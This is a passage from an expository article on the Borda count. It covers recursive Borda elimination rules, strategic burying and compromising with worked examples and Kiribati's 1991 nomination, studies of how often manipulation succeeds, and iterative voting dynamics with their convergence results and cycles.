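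Their central theorem is that a rule in this family always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes a candidate whose score is above the mean. The argument already given shows that such a rule always elects the Condorcet winner. The converse holds because the scores don't determine who the Condorcet winner is. In another five-voter election, two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and one ranks C, B, A. The scores are again 6, 7 and 2, but now B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two elections alike, so it has to keep both A and B. Goto and Nakada show that any candidate above the mean could be the Condorcet winner in some election with the same scores, or the same multiple of them.

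Baldwin's method removes as few candidates as the definition allows, and Nanson's removes as many as it can without risking the removal of a Condorcet winner. All other rules in the family that always elect the Condorcet winner fall between these two in how many they remove.

The paper also derives many of these rules from weakened versions of Young's axioms. No recursive Borda rule satisfies full consistency, so Goto and Nakada apply the principle only to the choice of whom to remove next. If two districts would both remove a candidate, the combined electorate must remove that candidate too. Another axiom requires the survivors to finish in the same order as if the removed candidates had never stood. These axioms, together with neutrality, cancellation and the requirement that a lone voter's favourite survive the first round, lead to recursive Borda rules. All of these rules elect the Condorcet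 winner, even though none of the axioms refers to head-to-head majorities.

One rule inside the range deserves attention. The strict Nanson rule removes only candidates below the mean and keeps those exactly on it. Felsenthal and Nurmi complain that many authors describe Nanson's own method this way by mistake, and the difference can change the winner. In an example of Nurmi's, six voters rank five candidates:

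| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 1 | A, D, B, C, E |
| 1 | A, D, E, B, C |
| 1 | B, C, E, D, A |
| 2 | C, E, D, B, A |

A ties with every rival and is the only candidate whom nobody beats. A's score of 12 equals the mean, so Nanson's method removes A in the first round, along with everyone else except C, who has 14. The strict version and Baldwin's method remove only E, leaving the other four tied on 9 points each.

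Goto and Nakada prove that the strict version has an advantage of each older method. As in Baldwin's method, a candidate who wins at least one comparison and loses none always finishes first, perhaps tied. Like Nanson's method, it removes in the first round any candidate who loses at least one comparison and wins none.

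## Insincere ballots in a single election

Most of the comparisons so far assume that voters rank the candidates truthfully, but voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a false ballot sometimes helps a voter under any rule that leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three candidates to win and does not let one voter decide the outcome. The Borda count shares this weakness with every serious alternative, but a false ballot can do more damage under it than under plurality.

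### Burying and compromising

In a Borda election with m candidates, one ballot can put either of two front-runners up to m−1 points ahead of the other. A voter who honestly ranks them first and second gives the favourite a lead of only 1 point. Moving the rival to last place raises that lead to m−1, so in a ten-candidate race the insincere ballot changes the gap between the two by as much as nine honest ones. Under plurality, an honest vote for a front-runner already gives that candidate the largest lead over the other that one ballot can give.

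Burying means ranking a strong rival below its place in one's true preferences to reduce its score. Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to keep out someone worse. Plurality voters compromise when they prefer a small party but vote for the less bad of two leading candidates. They can't bury anyone, because a plurality ballot counts only the first choice.

Every complete Borda ballot carries the same total number of points, so whatever a rival loses must go to somebody else. The five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A) shows where that can lead:

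| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One A-supporter ranks B last | 6 | 6 | 3 | A and B tie |
| Two A-supporters rank B last | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| All three rank B last | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| All three rank B last, and both B-supporters rank C first | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

Up to the fourth row, burying does what a majoritarian would want, since it elects the Condorcet winner. B's supporters cannot restore B's lead, because their honest ballots already put B first and A last. But they prefer C to A, so if they fear that A will win, they can compromise on C. C then wins, although all five voters prefer B to C.

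A's supporters get their last choice because they insincerely ranked B below a candidate they thought could not win. If one of them had voted honestly, A and C would have tied on 6 points.

### Why weak candidates can win

A voter who buries a rival must rank other candidates above it, and will naturally choose fillers, candidates who seem to have no chance. This works for one voter but can backfire when many do it. Suppose two camps of equal size each rank their own front-runner first and the other camp's last. Each front-runner gets m−1 points from half the voters and nothing from the rest, for a total of n(m−1)/2, which is the mean score of all the candidates. The fillers must therefore average the same score. Unless they are all tied, at least one of them scores above the mean and beats both front-runners, even if every voter thinks the fillers are the worst candidates in the race.

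A clear majority doesn't remove the danger. If every voter puts the same filler second, it scores n(m−2) points, while a front-runner with a share p of the voters scores pn(m−1). The front-runner wins only if

$$p > \frac{m-2}{m-1}$$

which is two thirds with four candidates and eight ninths with ten. With three candidates a bare majority is enough, so C needed the compromising ballots as well to win the five-voter election.

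### Kiribati in 1991

Kiribati's members of parliament used weak candidates on purpose. In 1991 they had to choose four nominees for president from eight names, and the popular incumbent couldn't stand again. Reilly, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease, reports that the government and a group of independents, the Waaki ae Boou, agreed to exchange preferences. The count came out as follows:

| Candidate | Group | 1st (4 points) | 2nd (3) | 3rd (2) | 4th (1) | Total |
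|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
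| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The totals fit a plan in which members of each allied group put their own leader first, the other group's leader fourth, and the two minor candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, in between. Boanareke and Tinga were nominated without any first-place votes, while Tito, the opposition leader, had ten and was not nominated. Tentoa, another popular party leader, came last. Boanareke and Tinga went home to their islands and didn't campaign, and together they got less than 10% of the national vote, which Teannaki won. With four places to fill, the allies benefited from giving two to candidates who posed no threat.

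Reilly thinks such schemes are practical in a small committee but unlikely in a mass election, where they would require far more information and coordination. He found no evidence of them in Nauru's general elections, but also very little evidence that they were absent.

### How often strategy could succeed

Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules to find out how often voters have such an opportunity. A rule counts as vulnerable in a given election if some group of voters could elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. The elections came from a spatial model, impartial culture, and American surveys from 1968 to 2008 in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100.

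The table gives the percentage of three-candidate elections that are vulnerable. The spatial model has 99 voters and four issues. The last two columns show how often burying alone or compromising alone would be enough in the survey data.

| Rule | Spatial model | Surveys | Burying alone | Compromising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs (drop the candidate with most last places, repeat) | 40 | 66 | 65 | 0 |
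| Range voting (score each candidate) | 47 | 59 | 45 | 22 |
| Approval voting | 47 | 58 | 50 | 22 |
| Borda count | 45 | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| Plurality | 21 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Minimax (elect the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest) | 20 | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| Instant runoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-round runoff | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The Borda count is among the methods most vulnerable to insincere ballots, and it becomes more vulnerable as the number of candidates grows. With six candidates in the survey data, it is vulnerable in 92% of elections, compared with 22% for instant runoff. The strategy is also easy to work out. In nearly all the survey elections where the Borda count is vulnerable, the group of insincere voters can succeed if they all rank their preferred challenger first and the candidate who would win under honest voting last.

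Candidates can also act strategically, by entering or withdrawing. Green-Armytage studied spatial elections with two candidates running and 35 more who might join. In 14% of these elections under the Borda count, and 3% under plurality, at least one outsider could get a winner they preferred by entering and losing. With 35 candidates already running, at least one could get a winner they preferred by withdrawing in 65% of elections under plurality, compared with 3% under the Borda count.

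These percentages measure opportunities for insincere voting, some of which are hard to use. The group may need to include almost half the electorate, its members must know roughly how everyone else will vote, and the other side must not respond.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested what a single voter could achieve with less knowledge. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to choose one voter's ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as the candidates' first-place totals or the winner of each head-to-head comparison. During training, it learned which ballots would have given the voter the best result. They then measured the voter's average gain in utility over honest voting,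 as a share of the gap in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably when given only who beat whom, and did better when they were also given the margins. They could be smaller than those needed for some other rules, which suggests that the strategy is easier to find. First-place totals were much less useful, and barely helped with six candidates. Under instant runoff, a voter with complete information had good opportunities to manipulate, but networks with limited information could exploit few of them.

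When voters and candidates had positions on two issues, even the best networks couldn't gain on average against the strict Nanson rule, an elimination method. Black's method was easier to manipulate, apparently because it sometimes falls back on the Borda count. But Holliday and colleagues studied only one strategic voter at a time, so their results don't cover cases where several voters bury the same rival and a filler wins.

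### What people do in the laboratory

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections for money with 144 subjects in Bonn. Three voters ranked four options, here called P, Q, R and S, for 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The payments gave one voter the preferences P, Q, R, S, and the other two Q, P, R, S and R, Q, P, S. If everyone votes honestly, Q wins with 10 points to P's 9. The first voter knew the other two voters' preferences and could elect P by submitting P, S, R, Q. That ballot ranks S, everyone's last choice, second and Q last, so P wins with 9 points to 8 each for Q and R.

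When the informed voters knew only the others' preferences, between 11% and 17% cast a ballot that would have elected P against honest opponents. When they also saw the others' actual ballots, about half of those who could get a better result by misreporting did so. Changing which option paid all three voters equally made no significant difference, so a dislike of unequal payments doesn't explain why more of them didn't misreport.

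Yet only 31% of informed voters reported their true rankings. Among those who knew only the others' preferences, 47% moved Q, their own second choice and the winner under honest voting, to the top. If the others voted honestly, this raised Q's lead from one point to three and protected the voter against a win by R or S. Burying Q left P only one point ahead, and a mistake by either of the others could make R win. The voter gained 5 units of money if P won instead of Q, and lost 6 in one version and 5 in the other if R won instead of Q.

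A quarter of the voters who knew only their own preferences also misreported them. They might have been trying to frustrate an informed opponent, so Kube and Puppe ran the election again with 96 new subjects and told everyone that nobody had extra information. Voters in the same two roles misreported about as often. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who turn up for an experiment want to do more than copy out their preferences.

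They regard the 50% rate as an upper limit for real elections, which are more complicated. This seems too confident, because their subjects learned the results only at the end and had no chance to improve with practice, while Kiribati's politicians could make a plan together. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared three rules in the laboratory and found that voters were most often honest under plurality, and also most often cast the ballot that served them best. Both were least common under the Borda count, so its voters often misreported their preferences without choosing the ballot that would have served them best.

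### The case for dishonest voters

When told how easily voters could manipulate his method, Borda is said to have replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men". Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, argues that this defence was unnecessary. An honest ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter feels, but a voter's willingness to misreport can reveal some of that information.

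In the earlier five-voter election, B wins the honest count although A's total utility is 4.6 and B's only 2.3. A's supporters give A a utility of 1, B 0.1 and C 0, so burying B could gain them 0.9 and would lose them only 0.1 if C won by accident. If two of them do it and nobody responds, A wins and total utility doubles. If A's supporters instead value B at 0.9, B's total rises to 4.7, which makes B the better winner. Burying B would then risk 0.9 to gain 0.1, so A's supporters have good reason to stay honest, and B wins.

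Lehtinen tested the idea with 201 voters, three candidates and 2,000 simulated elections for each set of assumptions. The rankings came from impartial culture. Each voter received a noisy estimate of the scores that honest voting would produce, and used it to judge how likely each candidate was to outscore each other candidate. Write U₁, U₂ and U₃ for a voter's utilities for their first, second and third choices, and p₁₂ for the voter's estimate of the probability that the first choice will outscore the second. A voter buries the second choice if

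$$\left(1-2\left|p_{12}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right)(U_1-U_2)-(1-p_{13})(1-p_{23})\left[p_{12}(U_1-U_3)+(1-p_{12})(U_2-U_3)\right]>\tau$$

The first part is the possible gain, which counts most when the race between the top two choices looks close. The second part is the possible loss if the third choice wins. The threshold τ represents the voter's reluctance to misreport. With utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and p₁₂ = 0.7, p₁₃ = 0.8 and p₂₃ = 0.7, the gain is 0.24 and the loss about 0.04, so the voter buries the second choice if τ is 0 but not if it is 0.25. If the second choice has a utility of only 0.2, the voter buries it at either threshold. The voter uses a similar formula to decide when to compromise.

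In nearly all the simulations, strategic voting made it more likely that the candidate with the highest total utility would win. The benefit was largest when some candidates tended to be well liked as second choices and others poorly liked. In those cases, strongly supported candidates gained more points from insincere ballots than they lost. The benefit mostly persisted when estimates were unreliable, and it also persisted when one group of voters with the same ranking voted honestly.

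Lehtinen doesn't claim that this makes the Borda count better than other rules, because related work found similar benefits from strategic voting under most common rules. The defence is also weaker for burying than for compromising. Total utility improved whatever the pattern of preferences when voters could only compromise, but when they could only bury, it improved only if there were large differences in how much people liked the various candidates as second choices.

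Lehtinen and the pessimists disagree partly about how to judge a winner. Strategic voting lowered Condorcet efficiency in the same simulations, so a majoritarian would draw the opposite conclusion. Lehtinen replies that if strength of feeling affects how people vote, it should also count when we judge the result. Counting it requires adding up utilities across voters, and Lehtinen accepts that no voter's scale should be vastly wider than another's.

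Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, avoid that requirement by counting how many voters prefer the strategic winner to the honest one. They find that between half and two thirds do in large three-candidate Borda elections. But their result covers only strong equilibria, in which no group of voters could all do better by changing their ballots together. That excludes C's victory in the five-voter election, because all five voters would gain by going back to their honest ballots.

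The results depend just as much on what voters are assumed to believe. Lehtinen assumes that voters estimate the scores under honest voting and don't consider that others may also be burying or compromising. Their estimates differ, so they don't all act at once. With τ at 0.25, which Lehtinen considers the most realistic value, only 10% to 12% of voters misreport. The filler wins the five-voter election only if all three A-supporters bury B and both B-supporters respond.

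Impartial culture also makes a disaster less likely. It gives all three candidates similar support, so there is seldom a candidate like C, whom everyone ranks below B, and an accidental winner is rarely much worse than the others. Lehtinen's results are therefore most reassuring for elections between three serious candidates in which voters have only a rough idea of how others plan to vote. They are much less reassuring for a committee like Kiribati's parliament, where members could coordinate their ballots and had several weak candidates to use as fillers.

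## Voters who revise their ballots in turn

In a small group, voters can often change their ballots after seeing how the vote is going. Users of the scheduling website Doodle can see the current totals and revise their choices, and committee members sometimes ask to do the same. *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) examined when such revisions end under plurality. Later authors applied its model, now called iterative voting, to the Borda count and other rules.

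### The model

The process has three steps:

1. Every voter submits a truthful ballot.
2. One voter who can get a better winner makes a best response, which is a change of ballot that gives the voter the best outcome available while all other ballots stay as they are.
3. Step 2 repeats, with the same voter or another, until nobody can improve the result.

Voters may change their ballots one at a time, in any order. They know the current scores but not one another's preferences. Each voter changes a ballot only when this produces a winner they prefer, without considering how others will respond. A fixed order of the candidates, such as alphabetical order, settles ties. The process can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots where no voter can get a better outcome by changing only their own. A rule converges if the process always stops, whatever the voters' preferences and whoever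 moves next.

In the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A), B starts one point ahead of A. If ties go to A, one A-supporter can elect A by burying B. The other two then have no reason to bury B. B's supporters are already doing all they can for B, and neither of them can raise C above 4 points, so the process stops after one move. If ties go to B, no A-supporter can change the winner, and the process stops before anyone moves. C can't win under either rule, although C won when all three A-supporters buried B and both B-supporters compromised.

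Starting from truthful ballots matters because most voting rules have too many equilibria for equilibrium alone to predict the winner. For example, if all five voters submit the ballot C, B, A, then C has 10 points to B's 5 and no single voter can change the winner, even though all five prefer B to C. Lev and Rosenschein (2016), in *Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules*, mention hundreds of thousands of equilibria in games with only 10 voters and 5 candidates. Voters can reach far fewer equilibria from truthful ballots, and those equilibria are more plausible.

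The model is not very informative about large elections. A voter who prefers X to the current winner already gives X at least one point more than the winner on a truthful ballot, and no ballot can give X a lead of more than m − 1. One voter can therefore close a gap of at most m − 2 points, and if the truthful winner leads by more than that, no voter can gain by changing their ballot. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, recommend the model mainly for small groups because ties and near-ties are common there.

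### Two voters who never stop

Lev and Rosenschein give an example with four candidates in which voters using the Borda count never stop revising their ballots. Voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D and voter 2's is C, D, B, A. First place earns 3 points and last place 0.

| | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful profile | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
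| Voter 1 moves | B, A, D, C | C, D, B, A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | B |
| Voter 2 moves | B, A, D, C | D, C, A, B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | D |
| Voter 1 returns to the truth | A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Voter 2 returns to the truth | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |

The last row is the same as the first, so the two voters can repeat the cycle forever. Every candidate wins once per cycle, including D, who came last on the truthful ballots.

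No row has a tie for first place. Tie-breaking could still change the sequence of ballots. If A won a four-way tie, voter 1 would start by submitting A, B, D, C, which leaves all four candidates on 3 points. But no tie-breaking rule can make the process stop. Either voter can elect any candidate whom the other doesn't currently rank last, by putting that candidate first and listing the others in the reverse of their order on the other ballot. The chosen candidate then has at least 4 points and nobody else has more than 3.

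Only one candidate can be last on a ballot, so voter 1 can always elect A or B, and voter 2 can always elect C or D. Voter 1 prefers A and B to C and D, while voter 2 prefers C and D to A and B. Whoever is winning, one of the two voters can get a better result by changing their ballot, so this election has no Nash equilibrium.

### Which scoring rules always settle

Lev and Rosenschein prove that plurality and veto converge when a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, and that no other positional scoring rule converges, whatever the tie-breaking method. The two-voter cycle above works for any four-candidate rule that gives different points to every place. The proof needs other cycles for rules that give some places equal points. One such rule, which gives a point to each voter's top two candidates out of four, lies between plurality and veto but can cycle when both of them converge.

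With three candidates, the corresponding result comes from Reyhani and Wilson, in *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules*. Let first place earn 1 point, second place s points and last place 0. They found a cycle for every s strictly between 0 and 1, which includes the Borda count at 1/2 and Nauru's points at 1/4. For s up to 1/2, two voters are enough, one with each of the rankings in the five-voter election. With Borda points and ties settled alphabetically, the cycle runs as follows:

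| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |

Voter 2 then returns to B, C, A and the cycle starts again. Here the tie-breaking order does matter. If ties went to B, voter 1 would gain nothing from the first move, and the truthful profile would be an equilibrium.

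Even plurality needs some conditions to guarantee convergence. A voter can often elect the same candidate with several different ballots, and the convergence proof requires the voter to choose the direct one, a vote for the new winner. Meir and colleagues give an example in which the votes cycle without this requirement. One voter always votes for A, voter 1 prefers A to B to C, and voter 2 prefers C to B to A. Suppose voter 1 is voting for B and voter 2 for C, so A wins a three-way tie alphabetically. Voter 2 switches to B, who wins. Voter 1 then switches from B to C, which restores the three-way tie and A's victory. Voter 2 switches to C, who wins, and voter 1 goes back to B, which returns the votes to where they started. Voter 1 could have ended the cycle by voting directly for A. For veto, the corresponding requirement is that voters veto the current winner.

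Whether voters' revisions can cycle also depends on the tie-breaking rule. For every scoring rule, including plurality, Lev and Rosenschein construct a tie-breaking rule that allows a cycle. In their plurality example with four candidates, B wins ties against C, C wins ties against D, and D wins ties against B.

### Why plurality settles and the Borda count need not

Under plurality, a candidate whom a voter abandons can't get back into contention. When voting starts from truthful ballots and a voter switches from X to Y, making Y the winner, X was already losing with that vote, so regaining it would still leave X losing. The previous winner keeps all its votes, because its supporters either like it best or have already given up on every candidate they like better. The score needed to win therefore hasn't fallen, and only Y has gained a vote, so any other candidate that one extra vote couldn't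 have elected before still can't be elected by one.

Each voter who moves chooses the best candidate they can make win. Better candidates never become winnable again, so each later move takes the voter further down their true ranking. This can happen at most m − 1 times per voter, so the process stops after at most n(m − 1) moves. For any other starting profile, Reyhani and Wilson prove limits of m + (m − 1)n moves for plurality and mn for veto.

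The argument fails for the Borda count because a voter who buries one candidate has to raise others. In the two-voter election with four candidates, voter 1's first move puts C last, which lifts D to third. Voter 2 can now elect D outright, which was possible only through a tie while voter 1 ranked D last. Voter 2 then buries B, which lifts A off the bottom of voter 2's ballot and lets voter 1 elect A. Each time a voter buries one candidate, the other voter becomes able to elect a new one. The winning score stays at 4 throughout, so it never forces the process to end.

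Taking turns also matters, even under plurality. Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, studied voters who all respond to the same poll at once, each allowing for a small chance that any other voter will change their vote. If the top two candidates in the truthful vote are both at least four votes ahead of everyone else, all the voters move to whichever of the two they prefer in one round and stay there. A closer race for second place can produce an endless cycle. In one election with three candidates and 27 voters, the totals repeat every five rounds and the ballots every ten. Larger electorates allow longer cycles.

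### Restricted moves that always settle

The Borda count does converge if voters limit themselves to certain kinds of move. In *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, Reijngoud and Endriss introduced k-pragmatists, voters who look only at the k candidates with the highest scores. In *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (2013), Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues added two moves called M1 and M2.

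| Restriction | What the voter does | What the voter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| k-pragmatist | Moves their favourite among the k leading candidates to the top | Who the k leading candidates are |
| M1 | Moves their true second choice to the top, unless the current winner is their first or second choice | The current winner |
| M2 | Looks at the candidates above the current winner on their present ballot, and moves to the top the one they like best among those who would then win | The scores |

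In each case the rest of the ballot keeps its order.

M1 allows each voter only one change, so the process stops after at most n moves. The same limit holds for k-pragmatists under any positional scoring rule. Endriss (2017) shows in *Iterative Voting* that the set of k leading candidates never changes. A k-pragmatist starts from a truthful ballot, so every candidate ranked above the voter's favourite leading candidate is outside the leading group. Moving that favourite to the top takes points only from these candidates. Each voter's favourite within the leading group therefore stays the same, and nobody needs to move twice.

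M2 can allow a voter several moves, so the proof uses the winning score instead. Suppose W is winning. The voter lifts a candidate who is already above W on the ballot, so W stays in the same place and keeps its score. The new winner now beats W, so it has either a higher score than W or the same score and a better place in the tie-breaking order. The winning score therefore never falls, and while it stays the same, each new winner is higher in the tie-breaking order than the last. No score can exceed n(m − 1), so the process must stop.

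In the two-voter election with four candidates, M2 ends the cycle after at most one move. C wins the truthful vote with 4 points. Voter 1 can lift B to the top by submitting B, A, C, D, which ties B and C on 4 points. If the tie goes to B, voter 2 has no useful response, because C is already at the top of voter 2's ballot and lifting D would give D only 3 points. If the tie goes to C, voter 1 has no reason to move.

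These restrictions mainly forbid burying. Voters can compromise by raising an acceptable candidate, but they can't push the current winner down. In the five-voter election, A's supporters already rank A first, so they have no move to make under M1, M2 or pragmatism with k at 2 or 3, and B wins. If ties go to A, this isn't a Nash equilibrium, because one A-supporter could still elect A by burying B. Meir notes in a survey chapter that, in general, a process with restricted moves may stop at profiles that aren't Nash equilibria.

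A determined voter seems to have little reason to accept such limits. In Green-Armytage's survey data, burying alone could change the result of more three-candidate Borda elections than compromising alone. *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules* also notes that these restrictions were designed to ensure convergence. The convergence proofs therefore apply to voters who are cautious, poorly informed or unwilling to bury, and don't show that ordinary strategic voters will stop changing their ballots.

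A milder assumption is truth-bias, under which voters return to their true rankings whenever they have nothing to gain by misreporting. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) lists it among the assumptions that researchers have used to obtain convergence. Truth-bias doesn't make the Borda count converge in the two-voter election with four candidates, because one voter always has something to gain.

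### How common the cycles are

Cycles are not rare with only two voters. The argument that the four-candidate election has no equilibrium applies whenever the voters' top two choices don't overlap. If both rankings are random, this happens one time in six, so at least a sixth of elections with two voters and four candidates can never settle.

In larger elections, by contrast, an equilibrium may exist but voters may not reach it. Whenever there are more voters than candidates, a profile in which everyone submits the same ballot is an equilibrium under the Borda count. Whether a series of best responses leads to any equilibrium can depend on who moves next.

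An example from Reyhani and Wilson has four voters and alphabetical tie-breaking. The true rankings are A > C > B for voters 1 and 2, C > A > B for voter 3, and C > B > A for voter 4.

| Move | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful profile | 5 | 1 | 6 | C |
| Voter 1 submits A, B, C | 5 | 2 | 5 | A |
| Voter 3 submits C, B, A | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Voter 2 submits A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 4 | A |
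| Voter 4 submits B, C, A | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer A to B. If voter 3 submits their true ranking, A wins by 5 points to B's 4 and C's 3. No voter can then get a better result by changing their ballot, so the process stops. If voter 1 submits their true ranking instead, A wins only on a three-way tie. Voter 4 can then elect C by submitting their true ranking, after which voter 1 submits A, B, C again and voter 4 submits B, C, A again. The ballots are then the same as in the last row of the table. Reyhani and Wilson report that 8 of the 12 ways of arranging these four voters don't converge.

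A voting rule is weakly acyclic if, from every profile, at least one series of improving moves leads to an equilibrium. This is much weaker than convergence, but it is enough for many practical purposes, because voters who move in random order, with some chance of choosing each improving ballot, will eventually reach an equilibrium. Meir and colleagues prove that plurality with random tie-breaking is weakly acyclic, although it can also cycle.

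The Borda count isn't weakly acyclic in general, because in some two-voter elections no sequence of moves reaches an equilibrium. Meir and colleagues note that all the known counterexamples have two voters, and think the count may well be weakly acyclic with more. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings to a two-voter cycle raises every candidate's score equally, so the original two can keep cycling as long as no one else changes their ballot. But one of the added voters may have a move that ends the cycle.

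For other rules, simulations suggest that endless cycles are very unusual. Koolyk and colleagues tested six rules that don't use positional scores, including instant runoff and minimax, after proving that each of them can cycle. Their elections had 10 voters and 4 candidates, with preferences drawn either at random or so that the candidates lined up along a single issue. About 78% of the truthful profiles were already equilibria. They ran each election 100 times with the voters moving in different orders. They detected no cycles in millions of runs, though they cut off fewer than 6,000 runs at 10,000 steps, and some of those may have been cycles. When voters did move, voting settled within 10 steps on average for most combinations of rule and type of response.

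These figures don't apply to the Borda count, which wasn't among the six rules. Grandi and colleagues did simulate repeated Borda elections, but they restricted how voters could change their ballots, and they had already proved that under two of these restrictions the changes must eventually stop. Neither set of simulations measures how often Borda voters would keep cycling through the same ballots if they were free to bury one another's candidates.

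## What repeated revision does to the winner

Repeated revision can't improve the average position of a Borda winner. The truthful winner already has the best average position on the voters' real rankings, so a candidate who replaces it can at best tie with it. Most other rules start lower and have something to gain. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, give an example for plurality with nine voters:

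| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 3 | C, B, A |

Each candidate has three first places, and A wins the tie alphabetically, although A's average position of 2.22 is the worst of the three. One of the voters who rank B, C, A can switch to C, who then wins. The voter who ranks B, A, C then switches to A, who wins a 4–4 tie. Finally, the other voter who ranks B, C, A switches to C, who wins 5–4 and has the best average position, 1.78. If the voters move in a different order, B can win instead, and B's average position of 2.0 is also better than A's. Under the Borda count, C wins the truthful vote by two points, and no single voter can overturn that lead.

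Revision can, however, raise Condorcet efficiency, since truthful Borda ballots miss about a tenth of Condorcet winners with three candidates under impartial culture. In the five-voter election (three ballots A, B, C and two B, C, A), A is the Condorcet winner but B wins the truthful count. If ties go to A, one A-supporter can elect A by ranking B last. The winner's average position then worsens from 1.6 to 1.8.

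One move can worsen the winner's average position only slightly, so a large loss takes a long series of moves. Starting from truthful ballots, one voter can close a gap of at most m − 2 points. If the process stops after that move, the new winner's average position is therefore at most (m−2)/n of a place worse than the original winner's. In the five-voter election that limit is a fifth of a place, which is exactly how much worse the new winner's average position is than B's.

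### The dynamic price of anarchy

Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, worked out how large the loss can become in iterative voting. Their dynamic price of anarchy is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\text{truthful score of the truthful winner}}{\text{truthful score of the equilibrium winner}}$$

over all truthful profiles and all the equilibria that best responses can reach from them. Both scores use the points of the rule in question. For plurality they count sincere first places, and for the Borda count they are truthful Borda scores. In the five-voter election the ratio is 7/6.

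| Rule | Candidates | Worst case for the equilibrium winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 or more | One point below the truthful winner |
| Veto | 3 | One point below the truthful winner |
| Veto | 4 or more | Ratio of at least m − 1 in some elections |
| Borda count | 4 or more | Ratio of at least n/4 in some elections |

Plurality does so well because its winning score never falls when voting starts from truthful ballots, so a candidate who starts two votes behind can never catch up. With n voters and m candidates, the truthful winner has at least n/m votes, which keeps the ratio at or below 1 + 2m/n when n ≥ 2m.

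Brânzei and colleagues conjecture that the ratio for veto never grows faster than the number of candidates. They prove that the ratio for the Borda count grows at least in proportion to the number of voters, which is usually much larger than the number of candidates. Their proof doesn't cover elections with three candidates.

### A winner whom almost everyone ranks last

The Borda result comes from a family of elections with several tied leaders, a filler E, and a candidate Z whom all but two voters rank last. With five candidates, the smallest election in the family has 33 voters:

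| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | P, Q, R, E, Z |
| 8 | Q, R, P, E, Z |
| 8 | R, P, Q, E, Z |
| 2 | E, Q, R, P, Z |
| 2 | E, R, P, Q, Z |
| 1 | E, P, Q, R, Z |
| 1 | Z, E, Q, R, P |
| 1 | Z, E, R, P, Q |

Ties go to R first, then Q, Z, P and E. The scores develop like this:

| Stage | P | Q | R | E | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful profile | 90 | 90 | 90 | 52 | 8 | R |
| After 3 opening moves | 92 | 92 | 92 | 51 | 3 | R |
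| After 24 burying moves | 76 | 76 | 76 | 27 | 75 | R |
| One Z-supporter puts Z first | 76 | 72 | 76 | 27 | 79 | Z |
| An E-supporter puts R first | 76 | 72 | 79 | 24 | 79 | R |
| The other Z-supporter puts Z first | 76 | 72 | 75 | 24 | 83 | Z |

In the opening moves, a voter who likes P best elects P by submitting P, Z, Q, R, E. Z's two supporters see that Z has no chance, so one compromises on Q and the other on R, and both move Z from first place to last. The three leaders are tied again, and Z has only 3 points.

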